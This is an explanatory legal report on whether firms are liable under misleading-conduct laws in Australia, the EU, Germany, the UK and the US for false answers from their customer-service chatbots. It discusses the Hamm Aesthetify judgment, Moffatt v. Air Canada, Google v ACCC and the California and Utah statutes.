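# Liability of firms for chatbot misstatements under existing misleading-conduct law

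## What misleading-conduct law forbids, and the question chatbots raise

Misleading-conduct law is the part of general consumer law that forbids businesses to mislead their customers, whatever technology they use. Much of it is decades older than the chatbots it may now have to govern. Legislators wrote it with salespeople, price tags and advertisements in mind, but made it broad enough to cover nearly any dealing with a customer. Firms now leave many of these dealings to service chatbots, which are chatbots that a firm runs on its own site or app to talk with customers about its own goods and services. These chatbots answer questions about prices, deliveries and refunds, and some of their answers are false.

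A customer of an online furniture shop wants a sofa in a custom fabric and asks the shop's chatbot whether she can return it if it doesn't suit the room. The chatbot replies that she can return it within 60 days for a full refund, so she orders it. The sofa doesn't suit the room, but the shop points to its terms, which don't allow returns of made-to-order furniture. No employee wrote a 60-day rule for sofas. Who is responsible for the chatbot's false statement: the shop, the company that built the chatbot, or the customer, who could have read the terms?

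### How correct documents yield a false answer

Most such chatbots are built on a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to predict, piece by piece, how a text is likely to continue. The shop, or a software vendor working for it, adds standing instructions to every conversation, such as being polite, sticking to furniture and not promising delivery dates. When the customer types her question, a search program finds the passages in the shop's documents that most resemble it and adds them to the conversation. The model receives the instructions, passages and question as one long text and continues it with an answer. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, keeps answers much closer to the shop's documents than the model's training alone would. But the model still writes every sentence anew, and unless the firm adds a further step, nothing checks the answer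 against the terms of sale before the customer reads it.

So the answer can be wrong even when every document is right. Suppose the shop has a returns page (30 days for furniture from stock), a mattress page (a 60-night trial) and, deep in its terms, a clause that excludes made-to-order goods. The search may pick up the mattress page, because it covers returns at length, and miss the clause, because it never mentions sofas. The model then merges the retrieved pages into an answer. If the search finds nothing useful, the model may fill the gap with a rule that shops usually have, since that is the most likely continuation. A hopeful question ("I can return it, right?") can also push the model toward a wrong answer.

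The usual word for a false or invented output that a model presents as fact is hallucination, though the merged mattress rule is closer to a misreading. Regulators know of both faults. The CMA, in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), warns businesses that some models misinterpret data and that some hallucinate. (The CMA is the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, and an AI agent is a system that carries out tasks, such as processing a refund, as well as answering.)

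The shop in the example is the deployer, the firm that puts a chatbot or agent in front of its customers, and it probably built very little of the system. The developer is the firm that made the underlying model. Often a vendor between them rents the model from the developer and sells shops a finished support chatbot. When the chatbot gives a wrong answer about the sofa, it may be that nobody at any of these firms decided what it should say about sofas.

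### The rule in four legal systems

Misleading-conduct rules differ in wording between countries, but they share a basic prohibition. A business must not, in the course of trade, say or do anything that misleads the people it reaches, or is likely to, in a way that bears on a decision of theirs, such as whether to buy.

Australia has the simplest version. Section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law, reproduced in Australian Competition Law's *Misleading or deceptive conduct*, forbids anyone in business to engage in conduct that is "misleading or deceptive" or likely to mislead or deceive. The section does not mention the customer's decision, but that decision matters when she claims money, because she must show that she lost it through the conduct. Section 29 is narrower and forbids businesses to make false or misleading representations about listed subjects, including price and the buyer's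 rights. A court may impose a financial penalty for a breach of section 29, according to a note to it in Australian Contract Law's *Australian Consumer Law*. The remedies for breaching section 18 alone are civil ones such as injunctions and damages, according to Consumer Affairs Victoria's guidance, *Misleading or deceptive conduct*.

Staying silent about a fact can also breach section 18 if the customer could reasonably expect the business to mention it. The Australian Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that recommends appliances from a retailer's own range. The retailer does not necessarily mislead customers if the chatbot fails to mention a lower price at a rival shop, but it may well mislead them if it lets them form a reasonable expectation that the chatbot will compare prices across all shops. Liability therefore depends largely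 on what customers can reasonably expect of the chatbot, which the firm influences by how it presents the chatbot to them.

After half a century, Australian courts have not fully settled whose understanding determines whether conduct is misleading. Pearce (2023), in *The target audience test for misleading or deceptive conduct in Australian law*, finds it unclear whether a court assessing conduct directed to a large audience should imagine a single representative member or consider the ordinary and reasonable members. Each chatbot answer goes to one customer, so this uncertainty matters mainly when a regulator complains about thousands of conversations at once.

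Under Article 6 of the European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), a commercial practice is misleading if it contains false information or is otherwise likely to deceive the average consumer, and if it is also likely to cause the consumer to make a transactional decision they would not otherwise have made. The false information must concern a subject on a list that includes price, the trader's qualifications and the consumer's rights, which covers many of the questions people ask service chatbots.

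The term "transactional decision" covers decisions about whether, how and on what terms to buy, pay for, keep or dispose of a product, or to exercise a contractual right, including a decision to do nothing. A customer who drops a valid refund claim because of a chatbot's answer has therefore taken a transactional decision.

The average consumer is a legal standard, described in the preamble to the EU directive as a person who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". The preamble adds that national courts use their own judgement, rather than a statistical test, to decide how such a person would typically react. Where a firm aims a practice at a particular group, such as children, the standard is the average member of that group.

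A directive works through national statutes, and Germany's shows how much the remedy can matter. Section 5 of the *Act against Unfair Competition* (2010), known as the UWG, closely follows the directive's definition. Section 8 lets competitors, listed trade associations and qualified consumer bodies sue for an order to stop, without showing that the firm was careless. Section 9 gives consumers damages, but only if the firm acted intentionally or negligently. A German shop that was not at fault could therefore be ordered to stop its chatbot's misleading statements and still owe the sofa customer nothing under the UWG.

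The UK has kept the European scheme since leaving the EU. Since April 2025 the rules have been in the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, which defines misleading actions to include giving false or misleading information about a product, a trader or "any other matter relevant to a transactional decision", a phrase that makes the UK list open-ended. The CMA and local trading standards authorities enforce the Act, and a firm that breaks the law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, according to the CMA. The Act also contains new rights for consumers to sue to undo the contract or to get a discount or damages, but those rights were not yet in force in April 2026. Until they are, consumers keep their rights under the 2008 regulations, according to MyLawyer's commercial guide, *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*.

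In the United States, the federal rule is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces and which declares deceptive acts or practices unlawful. The Act does not define deception, so the FTC (1983) set out a three-part test in a policy statement that is still the starting point. First, the firm must have said, left out or done something likely to mislead its customers. Second, the FTC judges this from the standpoint of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. Third, the statement, omission or practice must be material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's choice or conduct regarding a product.

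The middle part protects firms from outlandish readings. The statement repeats an old ruling that a baker may sell "Danish pastry" made in America, even if a few people believe it all comes from Denmark. A chatbot's answers about cost or refunds easily meet the last part, because the FTC presumes express claims to be material. Consumers cannot sue under section 5, but every state has its own statute against deceptive trade practices. Most of these statutes let consumers sue, and some require proof that the seller knew the claim was false.

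| Rule | Is fault needed? | Who can sue or enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Australia: Australian Consumer Law, ss 18 and 29 | No | Regulators; anyone affected |
| EU: directive, Arts 5–7 | Not for an order to stop; member states set the conditions for compensation | Bodies with a legitimate interest, including competitors, in court or through a public authority; consumers who suffer harm |
| Germany: UWG, s 5 | Not for an order to stop; intent or negligence for damages | Competitors, listed associations, chambers of commerce; consumers for damages |
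| UK: 2024 Act, ss 225–227 | Not for action by a regulator | CMA, local trading standards, the Department for the Economy in Northern Ireland; consumers, for now, under the 2008 regulations |
| US: FTC Act, s 5 | No | FTC only |
| US: state statutes | Varies | State attorneys general; in most states consumers too |

### Four neighbouring claims

A false chatbot answer can give rise to other claims as well, and people often run them together with this one.

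In common-law countries, someone who reasonably relies on a careless false statement and suffers a loss as a result can sue for negligent misrepresentation. The sofa customer would use this claim to recover her money, arguing that the shop took too little care over what its chatbot told people. A Canadian tribunal decided the best-known case so far, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, on this ground. Only the customer can bring the claim, and she must prove carelessness and loss, which a regulator does not have to prove under section 18 or section 5.

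A binding contractual promise entitles the customer to the thing promised. Here she would argue that the 60 days became a term of her contract, and would demand the refund itself. Misleading-conduct law does not generally entitle her to what was promised. Consumer Affairs Victoria advises that a business which advertises a wrong price by mistake need not sell at that price, though it must withdraw the product until it has corrected the error. The European directive likewise does not affect the law on the formation and effect of contracts. A chatbot's answer can therefore mislead without binding the firm, and can also bind the firm without misleading the customer if the firm honours what the chatbot offered.

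Defamation law protects the reputation of the person a false statement is about. If the shop's chatbot falsely tells a customer that a named local upholsterer has a fraud conviction, the upholsterer has the claim, and the customer may have lost nothing.

Product liability would not help the sofa customer, because it concerns injury and she has only lost money. Under the Australian rules, a manufacturer is liable for harm from goods that are less safe than people are generally entitled to expect. Some respondents to the Australian Treasury wanted this rule to cover chatbots and character avatars that encourage users to harm themselves. The rule covers goods, not services, and the review found the line between the two uncertain for products that run on AI. To reduce the uncertainty, it suggests amending the statute's list of items that count as goods.

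### The argument that chatbots put to the test

The case for holding the shop liable under misleading-conduct law has five premises.

1. The chatbot's output is the firm's own conduct.
2. The firm's lack of fault is no excuse, or, where the rule does require fault, the claimant can show it.
3. The output misleads the people whom the rule protects.
4. A warning that the chatbot can make mistakes does not cure this.
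5. Someone is able to enforce the rule, and has reason to.

If all five hold, the shop is liable for the invented 60 days under existing law. Governments and regulators mostly believe they do. A review by the Australian Treasury concluded that existing protections are generally well adapted to AI. In a precedent from before the current chatbots, the Australian regulator won penalties in 2022 against Trivago, a hotel-comparison site, because an algorithm had produced outputs that misled consumers. The review is the government's reading of its own statute and does not bind a court.

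American officials take much the same view. Sayyed (2026), commenting on a recent FTC proposal, treats it as settled that AI products are not exempt from section 5, and cites four recent enforcement matters: DoNotPay, IntelliVision, Evolv Technologies and Workado. All four concerned companies' claims about their AI, rather than false statements an AI made to customers about a company's other products or services, so they support the argument only indirectly.

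Attribution is the legal step that treats a chatbot's output as the conduct of a particular firm, and the statutes were plainly written with people in mind. The European directive's definition of a trader includes anyone acting in the trader's name or on its behalf. Under the German UWG, the owner of a business is also liable for infringements by "a member of staff or by a person exercising a mandate". A language model is neither, and a court in Hamm, Germany, had to deal with this gap. The CMA avoids the problem by treating a firm as responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even when someone else designed or supplied the agent.

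The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, prefers to think of AI agents as tools. *A view from DC*, by Zweifel-Keegan, reports him saying in September 2026 that if someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. This fits an agent that carries out an order better than it fits a chatbot that invents a refund rule without being told to.

The newest doubt concerns fault, and it comes from the same agency. In July 2026 the FTC published for comment a proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on how section 5 applies to companies that market AI systems. The law firm Spencer Fane, in *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026), interprets it to mean that wrong answers caused by real technical limits do not breach section 5 on their own, although a company may still deceive by overstating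 its system's accuracy. On its face, that would excuse many hallucinations.

The proposal would help the shop less than it would help a developer. It rests on AI companies' promise, when they sell an AI system, to provide the most accurate answer the technology allows, and an honest technical error is consistent with that promise. The sofa customer was not buying an AI system. She relied on a plain statement about her right to a refund, and under the 1983 test the question is whether such a statement was likely to mislead her. The Spencer Fane summary itself notes that a company's motives make no difference to deception. In Australia, the Treasury heard the complaint that liability without fault, which applies even if a firm acted honestly and took reasonable care, is hard on businesses whose chatbots hallucinate, but saw this as no reason to re-examine the rule.

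Suppose the shop had printed "AI can make mistakes" beneath the chat window. The FTC wrote in 1983 that pro forma disclaimers may not cure an otherwise deceptive message, and Consumer Affairs Victoria tells businesses that they cannot hide behind small print. But a short notice right under the answer is hardly small print in the traditional sense, and it affects what a reasonable customer would take the answer to mean. This report treats the warning and the misleading effect as separate premises only because firms rely so heavily on the warning, whereas a court would probably weigh them together.

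For enforcement, the differences in the table matter more than the definitions. The same false answer about a sofa would give an Australian customer a claim without proof of fault, a German customer a claim for damages only if the shop was at least negligent, and an American customer no remedy under the federal rule unless the FTC chose to act. A regulator with limited staff has little reason to pursue one refund, but more if the chatbot has given the same answer to everyone who asked.

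## Whether a chatbot's answer counts as the firm's own statement

The first premise is that a chatbot's answer is the firm's own conduct. When a shop assistant misquotes the returns policy, hardly anyone would dispute that the shop has misquoted it, but when a chatbot does so, the shop can argue that no person chose the words and that every document it supplied was correct.

The most detailed court ruling on that reply probably comes from Germany. On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm decided a case that the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW had brought against Aesthetify, a company that offers minimally invasive beauty treatments. The association has published the judgment.

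### Three false answers about two doctors

Aesthetify's managing directors, who appear in public as Dr Rick and Dr Nick, are both doctors at the company. Neither is a *Facharzt*, the German term for a medical specialist who has completed recognised further training in a field and passed an exam. The company's website never described them as specialists, though it advertised the specialist titles of its other current and former doctors.

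The site also had a chatbot that answered questions and offered to book appointments. On 3 April 2025 a visitor asked it whether Rick and Nick were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said they were, added that they had the necessary expertise and offered an appointment. When the visitor asked which specialist title they held, it called them specialists in aesthetic medicine. When asked simply whether they were specialists, it answered that they were specialists in aesthetic treatments. Neither man held the first title, and the other two do not exist.

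Aesthetify said that a contractor had built the chatbot and trained it only on the company's own website texts and FAQs. Verbraucherzentrale NRW accepted that these texts contained nothing false about the directors' qualifications. As in the sofa example, the chatbot gave a false answer even though the documents were true. A plausible explanation is that the model attached the other doctors' titles to the two best-known names on the site, but nobody established the cause.

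The association sent a warning letter a week later. Aesthetify switched the chatbot off at once, then had the model instructed to respond neutrally to any question containing the word "Facharzt" and had a filter added to remove that word from its output. The company admitted that the answers had been false and called them a regrettable technical oversight, but it refused to sign an undertaking to pay a penalty if the statements recurred. German courts presume that a firm that has broken the rule once may do so again, and fixing the fault alone does not normally rebut that presumption, so the association sued.

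The association won on every point. The court ordered Aesthetify to stop describing the directors by any of the three titles, threatened a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach, and awarded the association the €260 cost of its warning letter, plus interest. No customer was a party, and no one had to show that a patient had booked a treatment because of the answers.

### The company's defence and the court's replies

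Aesthetify argued that the answers were not its conduct. It said that the chatbot worked autonomously within the limits set for it by calculating statistical probabilities, and that nobody steered or checked individual answers, so no human decision lay behind them. It also said it was impossible to find out whether the error came from the wording of the question, faulty training data, missing safeguards or some mixture of these. The association said it could not know whether this description was right. The court mostly assumed that it was, but found that it made no difference.

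Germany's unfair competition statute, the UWG, applies to "commercial acts", defined as a person's conduct that benefits a business and is directly connected with selling its goods or services. The Hamm court read "conduct" broadly to include the use of technical means. It relied on a 2021 decision of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, about an online program that generated contracts from customers' entries. The Federal Court of Justice had treated generating the contracts as the act of the company behind the program, although no employee worked on the individual contracts. That decision arose under the statute on legal services, so the Hamm court was extending it to misleading statements.

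The court acknowledged that it was also extending the contract-generator ruling to a different kind of software. The generator assembled blocks of text that people had written in advance, whereas a language model composes new sentences. The judges answered that both programs handle each query without human involvement, and that the chatbot too drew on material its operator had supplied. This is the weakest part of the reasoning, because using a text as raw material is very different from reproducing it, and the false titles did not appear in the supplied texts. The analogy is more convincing on the court's other point, that in both cases people decided to offer customers this particular software, configured in this particular way. The court attributed the contractor's decisions to the company because the UWG makes a business answer for those who act on its mandate.

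The judges' main evidence of control was that Aesthetify had easily been able to stop the chatbot from making claims about specialist titles. In their view, this showed that it had decisive influence over how the chatbot dealt with customers. The repair is limited evidence, because a filter on the word "Facharzt" works when someone already knows which word causes trouble, and it would not have stopped an invented refund rule. It would be poor evidence if attribution required control over each answer, but the court's test is looser. The court attributes the output to the operator because the operator sets the system going and has sufficient influence over it.

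Nearly every shop would meet that test, since a shop can almost always instruct its chatbot, restrict its subjects or switch it off. The law firm Härting reaches the same conclusion in its summary of the case, and adds that a company's risk is unpredictable because it will often learn of an infringement only from the faulty answer. The test would be hardest to apply to a small shop that puts a vendor's chatbot on its site and cannot change the instructions. Even that shop chose to install the chatbot and can remove it, and the vendor may count as acting on its mandate, as Aesthetify's contractor did.

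Aesthetify also wanted the court to apply a more lenient test, the duty of care that German competition law imposes on firms whose business creates a serious risk that other people will break the rules. For example, the operator of an online marketplace must take possible and reasonable steps against unlawful offers by its sellers. Under that duty a firm is liable only if it neglected to check or intervene, and Aesthetify said that no careful company would have foreseen these answers. The court held that the duty did not apply because a chatbot is not a third party, so Aesthetify was liable for its own infringement.

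For its last argument on attribution, the company relied on a 2013 decision of the Federal Court of Justice. In that case, a search engine's autocomplete suggestions had infringed a person's rights, and the court held that the operator was liable only if it had breached a duty to check. The Hamm judges replied that the decision concerned liability for contributing to an interference with someone's rights, a form of liability that German courts no longer apply to breaches of conduct rules such as those in the UWG.

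### The fallback ruling, and the appeal

The judges also found that Aesthetify would lose even if it were right about the test. The 2013 decision counted against the company because Aesthetify's role was not purely technical and passive. It processed visitors' questions in its own program and gave them the results as its own answers.

Aesthetify could also have prevented the error. People considering cosmetic treatment want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, partly because the media have reported on botched procedures for years. Aesthetify evidently knew this, because it advertised the titles of its other doctors. It denied doing so in its first response to the claim but conceded it shortly before the hearing. The courts also set stricter standards on health matters. A careful operator would therefore have expected users to ask about the two directors and should have realised that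 the chatbot might hallucinate an answer. The repair was easy in April, so the company could reasonably have made it before launch.

The duty-of-care test covers fewer cases than the main ruling because it depends on the firm being able to foresee the question and easily prevent the false answer. A furniture shop should expect questions about returns, but it might not expect to be asked whether a discontinued fabric meets a foreign fire standard, so it could escape liability for a false answer to that question. Under the main ruling, the shop would be responsible for false answers to both. The judges did not decide, under either approach, whether a firm is liable when a customer's leading question provokes the false answer.

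The law firm CMS explains in *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) that the court gave permission to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the case depends on new legal questions about attributing a chatbot's false information to the firm. CMS listed the judgment as not yet final in June 2026, though Eckert (2026) already called it a landmark in *Liability for AI*. It is unclear whether Aesthetify has since appealed, and no decision from the higher court is known. Until that court rules, other German courts are free to reason differently.

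### Tool, employee or outsider

The arguments in Hamm reflect different ideas of how a chatbot relates to the firm that runs it. The court treated the chatbot as a tool, like a recorded telephone message or a machine that prints price labels. If a label machine misprints a price, the shop has displayed the wrong price, whether or not the machine exceeded its instructions. On this view, the chatbot needs no legal status of its own, and its answer counts as the firm's statement as long as the firm was running it.

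The FTC chairman's view that a tool does as it was told does not clearly cover a refund rule that a chatbot invented. The Hamm ruling does, because attribution there depends on the firm's decision to run the tool, whether or not anyone ordered the particular output. But attribution also depends on the firm's control over the tool. If a developer advertises how independently its system works, a deployer might one day use that advertising to argue that it had no control.

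The second idea is that a chatbot resembles an employee, the comparison that the CMA uses for AI agents. The comparison is attractive because the law already holds employers responsible for much of what staff do against orders. An employer answers for what employees say in the course of their work, and a customer may generally rely on authority that the employer appears to have given them. On this view, a shop could not defend itself by showing that it had told the chatbot not to discuss refunds. The comparison helps most where the chatbot makes promises or concludes contracts, since those raise the question of authority directly.

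Comparing a chatbot to an employee is awkward for claims that require fault. In common-law countries, an employer's liability for an employee's carelessness usually depends on the employee's own negligence, but a chatbot cannot be negligent because it owes nobody a duty. The claimant would have to look for carelessness among the people who chose, configured or tested the chatbot, which means treating it as a tool. The comparison also gives the firm an argument it would not have if the chatbot were considered a tool. Employers are not responsible for everything an employee does outside the job, so a firm could argue that a wild hallucination was outside the chatbot's job.

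Under the third idea, the chatbot is an outsider, and the firm is responsible for its answers only if it failed in some duty to supervise. Air Canada took the strongest version of this position when it called its chatbot a separate legal entity, and Aesthetify's duty-of-care argument was more cautious. A firm that had no reason to expect an error would owe nothing for it until somebody complained, so customers who received the early false answers would bear the loss. Firms would also benefit from not looking too closely at what their chatbots told people. A customer misled by a marketplace seller can at least sue the seller, but a chatbot has no money and cannot be a defendant.

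A court may treat a chatbot as the firm's tool or like an employee, but the choice makes little difference to an order to stop a misleading statement, because the firm is responsible either way. The distinction matters mainly when liability to pay money depends on fault. To avoid attribution altogether, a firm has to persuade the court that the chatbot is an outsider or that the statement came from someone else.

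### Google and the misleading advertisements

The second of those routes succeeded in Australia's highest court, the High Court, in *Google Inc v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2013). The case concerned paid advertisements on Google's results pages between 2005 and 2008. For example, a person who searched for "harvey world travel" could see an advertisement headed "Harvey Travel" that led to the site of a competitor, STA Travel. By the time the case reached the High Court, nobody disputed that the advertisements were misleading. The remaining question was whether Google, as well as the advertisers, had engaged in misleading conduct under section 52 of the Trade Practices Act, the predecessor of today's section 18.

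The court below had held that Google itself engaged in misleading conduct, because the advertisement was Google's own response to the user's query and "it is Google's technology which creates that which is displayed". If this reasoning had stood, attributing a chatbot's answer to the firm would need little discussion in Australia, since the answer is even more plainly a response created by technology.

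All five judges of the High Court of Australia rejected the lower court's conclusion. Three of them, writing together, applied the established principle that a business can break section 52 even if it acted honestly and reasonably, but does not necessarily make a statement itself when it merely passes on another's information without vouching for it. The test is whether ordinary and reasonable members of the audience would think the business had adopted or endorsed the statement. Google had not done so, because the advertiser had determined every relevant part of the advertisement, including the headline, the text, the web address and the keywords that triggered it, and Google's technology merely assembled what others had provided. Users could see the heading "Sponsored Links" and the advertiser's address, and understood that the message was the advertiser's.

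A shop might use this reasoning to argue that if a search engine is not the author of an automated response, neither is a shop. It could say that it, too, only displays what technology returns in response to a query, and that the words come from another company's model.

The argument fails, I think it fair to say on the judgment's own terms, because it puts the shop in the wrong seat.

Google's keyword insertion feature let an advertiser have the headline filled automatically with whatever words the user had searched for. The three judges held that the advertiser was still the author. A business that sets up software to compose messages about its own goods is in much the same position as the advertiser, whoever supplied the software.

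The facts Google relied on are also reversed for a service chatbot. Google argued that only the advertiser knew whether it was connected with the rival named in its headline, whereas a shop knows its own returns policy better than anyone. Google's users saw another company's web address beside the message, while the sofa customer sees the shop's name and asks about the shop's own terms. No one else has made a statement about 60-day returns that the shop could be passing on, including the developer, which probably knows nothing about the shop's returns policy.

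A more serious objection is that the advertisers chose or at least knew the words that would appear, whereas the shop did not. An advertiser can roughly predict the headline that keyword insertion will produce, but a language model's sentences are much harder to predict. It is uncertain whether Australian judges would call the shop the "author" of such a sentence, because the 2013 case involved no text of this kind. But section 52 did not require a business to know or intend that its conduct would mislead, and section 18 repeats its wording. If a company can be liable without knowing that its statement is false, it would be odd to excuse it because it also did not know what the statement was.

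Hayne J's reasoning would weaken that objection further. He agreed that Google should win, but only because of unchallenged findings and the way the regulator had framed its case. He denied that a publisher is liable only if it endorses or adopts a statement. The first question, in his view, was always what the defendant did, and displaying a misleading message to people who would not otherwise see it is itself conduct that can mislead them. On that approach, a court could ask whether showing customers the chatbot's answer was likely to mislead them, without deciding who authored it. The other judges did not go that far. Heydon J thought it a "very extreme conclusion" that a search engine always makes the claims in its advertisers' messages.

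The 2013 ruling does help a firm whose chatbot relays other people's statements. Suppose the furniture shop's chatbot draws on a manufacturer's brochure that claims the fabric is stain-proof. If the chatbot tells a customer that "the manufacturer describes the fabric as stain-proof", the shop may only be passing the claim on. If it just says that the fabric is stain-proof, the customer is more likely to think the shop is vouching for the claim. Language models often leave out the source when they summarise, so a firm can lose this protection unintentionally.

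### A Berlin ruling on AI summaries

A German court has since applied reasoning close to that of the Australian judges to generated text. On 1 June 2026, less than three weeks after the Hamm judgment, the regional court LG Berlin II (2026) refused a perfume company an injunction against a search engine operator. The search engine used generative AI to write summaries above its results and to answer questions in a separate mode. Users who asked for cheap imitations of the company's perfumes received lists of them with links to the sellers.

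The company argued that the operator was using its trade marks. Under European case law, such a use requires active conduct, control over the use, and a place in the operator's own commercial communication. The Berlin judges found no such use. They reasoned that an ordinary user understands that the AI is only a new format for search results and does not expect the operator to create its own content. They also thought the operator had no determining influence on what the summaries contained, even though the AI wrote a new text for every query, because the content depended on what third parties had published and how well it matched the query.

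The two German rulings concern different statutes. The Berlin court never reached the UWG question that the Hamm court decided, because the perfume company and the search engine were not competitors and the company's UWG claim failed on that ground. Still, the courts treat control differently. The Hamm court's main evidence of influence was the operator's ability to add an instruction or a filter, which a search engine operator also has. The Berlin court asked instead whether the operator had actually steered the content, for instance by favouring its advertising customers as sources, and found no sign that it had.

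A service chatbot that answers from the firm's own documents passes both tests, because the firm picks the sources and customers expect information about its prices and staff to come from the firm itself. The disagreement matters for chatbots that also search the open web. If the furniture shop's chatbot finds its fabric-care advice on a stranger's blog, the advice is the shop's own statement under Hamm's reasoning, while a court that followed Berlin might ask whether the customer could see that it came from elsewhere.

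### Laws that forbid blaming the AI

California is one of two American states that have dealt by statute with the argument that an AI acted autonomously. Its Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers civil cases against anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, these defendants may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The bill's author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, had more serious harms in mind than refund disputes. Her office's press release, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), refers to cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide.

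The ban, which the law firm Baker Botts calls "narrow but targeted", still lets a defendant offer evidence about causation and foreseeability and argue that another person or company was partly to blame. These exceptions address an objection from the California Chamber of Commerce and the industry group TechNet, which feared that courts would exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved. They also allow much of what Aesthetify argued. In a California negligence case, a firm could not argue that it is not responsible because the chatbot gave the answer, but it could argue that no careful firm would have foreseen that answer.

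Staff of the California Senate Rules Committee, in *AB 316* (2025), knew of no defendant who had won by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. Their only example of an attempt was Air Canada's, which failed in Canada. They described existing law as already holding organisations responsible for negligent design, testing and deployment, and presented the bill as ruling out this way of deflecting blame before anyone succeeded with it. The Senate's appropriations committee warned that removing the defence might make plaintiffs more likely to win and so encourage more lawsuits. The two views are consistent only if the defence had deterred some people from suing even though it had never succeeded.

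Utah's rule fits misleading statements much better. Section 13-77-102 of the *Utah Code* covers the consumer-protection statutes that the state's Division of Consumer Protection enforces. A business accused of violating one of them cannot defend itself by arguing that generative AI "made the violative statement", committed the act or helped to commit it. The Utah Legislature adopted the rule in 2024 and re-enacted it in almost the same words the next year in *S.B. 226*. The 2024 act let the division fine businesses up to $2,500 per violation but did not let consumers sue under it, according to Mondaq's *Utah enacts AI focused consumer protection bill*.

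In the sofa example, Utah's rule would directly address the shop's argument that the chatbot, not the shop, made the statement. It is less clear whether California's would. Its wording assumes that the AI harmed the plaintiff, which fits a customer who lost money. It fits less well in a case like Hamm, where an association with no loss of its own sought only an order to stop. Under either rule, a claimant must still prove everything else the law requires. If a state's statute requires that the seller knew its claim was false, a shop that did not know what its chatbot was saying can still deny that it knew.

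Both laws therefore mostly restate what courts would probably have held anyway. Their practical value is that they settle the question in advance. The Hamm judgment came thirteen months after the false answers about Dr Rick and Dr Nick. Most of the legal argument was about attribution, and the court still thought the question new enough to let the Federal Court of Justice decide it. A Utah regulator with the same three answers could have gone straight to whether they misled anyone.

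## Whether the firm must have been careless

When a chatbot's false answer counts as the firm's own statement, the firm can be liable under section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law even if it was careful, because the section imposes liability without fault. It is no defence that the firm bought a reputable product, supplied correct documents and tested the result. Those facts can be a complete defence to a claim for negligent misrepresentation, because the customer has to prove that the firm took too little care. A customer may therefore lose in negligence but win under section 18 over the same answer and the same loss.

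The customer in the Air Canada case had to prove carelessness, and succeeded.

### A bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to find a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the support chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because a close relative has died. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) reproduces the chatbot's answer, which told customers who had "already travelled" to claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue by filling in a refund form. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to another page of the site, which contradicted the answer by stating that the airline would not consider requests once travel was complete.

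Moffatt also telephoned the airline that day. An employee said the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way, but there is no evidence that they discussed claiming it afterwards. Moffatt booked the outward flight for C$794.98 and, five days later, the return for C$845.38, then applied for the reduced fare on 17 November. Months of emails followed, and in February 2023 Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An employee conceded that the answer contained "misleading words" and pointed out the link to the correct page. The employee said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but the airline still refused the refund.

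Moffatt took the dispute, without a lawyer, to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a body in British Columbia that hears small claims of up to C$5,000, according to the law firm Lerners. Moffatt did not name a legal ground. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, treated the complaint as one of negligent misrepresentation, which under a 1993 decision of the Supreme Court of Canada requires the claimant to prove five things:

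1. The firm owed the claimant a duty of care.
2. Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. It made the statement negligently.
4. The claimant reasonably relied on the statement.
5. The reliance caused the claimant a loss.

The airline owed its customer a duty of care as a service provider, and it could hardly deny that the answer was misleading. It argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but gave no reason. Rivers read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". In his view, the chatbot was just a part of the website, and the airline was responsible for everything on its website.

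On reliance, he saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. He also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price, since Moffatt had looked into the fares before booking and pursued the refund as the chatbot had described. Air Canada also invoked its tariff but never filed the relevant part, so it failed to prove that defence.

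The damages were meant to put Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the false statement. Rivers calculated them as the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the C$380 fare plus taxes and charges. He accepted the C$380 because the airline, which was best placed to know the real figure, had offered no other. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, for a total of C$812.02. The calculations seem to contain two addition errors of C$10 each, both to Moffatt's disadvantage, so the damages should have been C$670.88 on the tribunal's own figures.

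### What the airline did wrong

Only the finding of carelessness separates this claim from liability without fault, and the Civil Resolution Tribunal dealt with it in a single paragraph. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate. In support, he noted that the airline had not explained why its "Bereavement travel" page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. These are good reasons to believe that Moffatt was entitled to trust the chatbot's answer, but they don't identify anything the airline should have done differently.

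Barry Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, made this criticism in a commentary on the ruling. Air Canada had told the tribunal nothing about the nature of its chatbot. Sookman thought the airline might have defended itself by explaining how it had trained and tested the system, and arguing that the answer was wrong but not negligent. He expected later cases to focus on this point.

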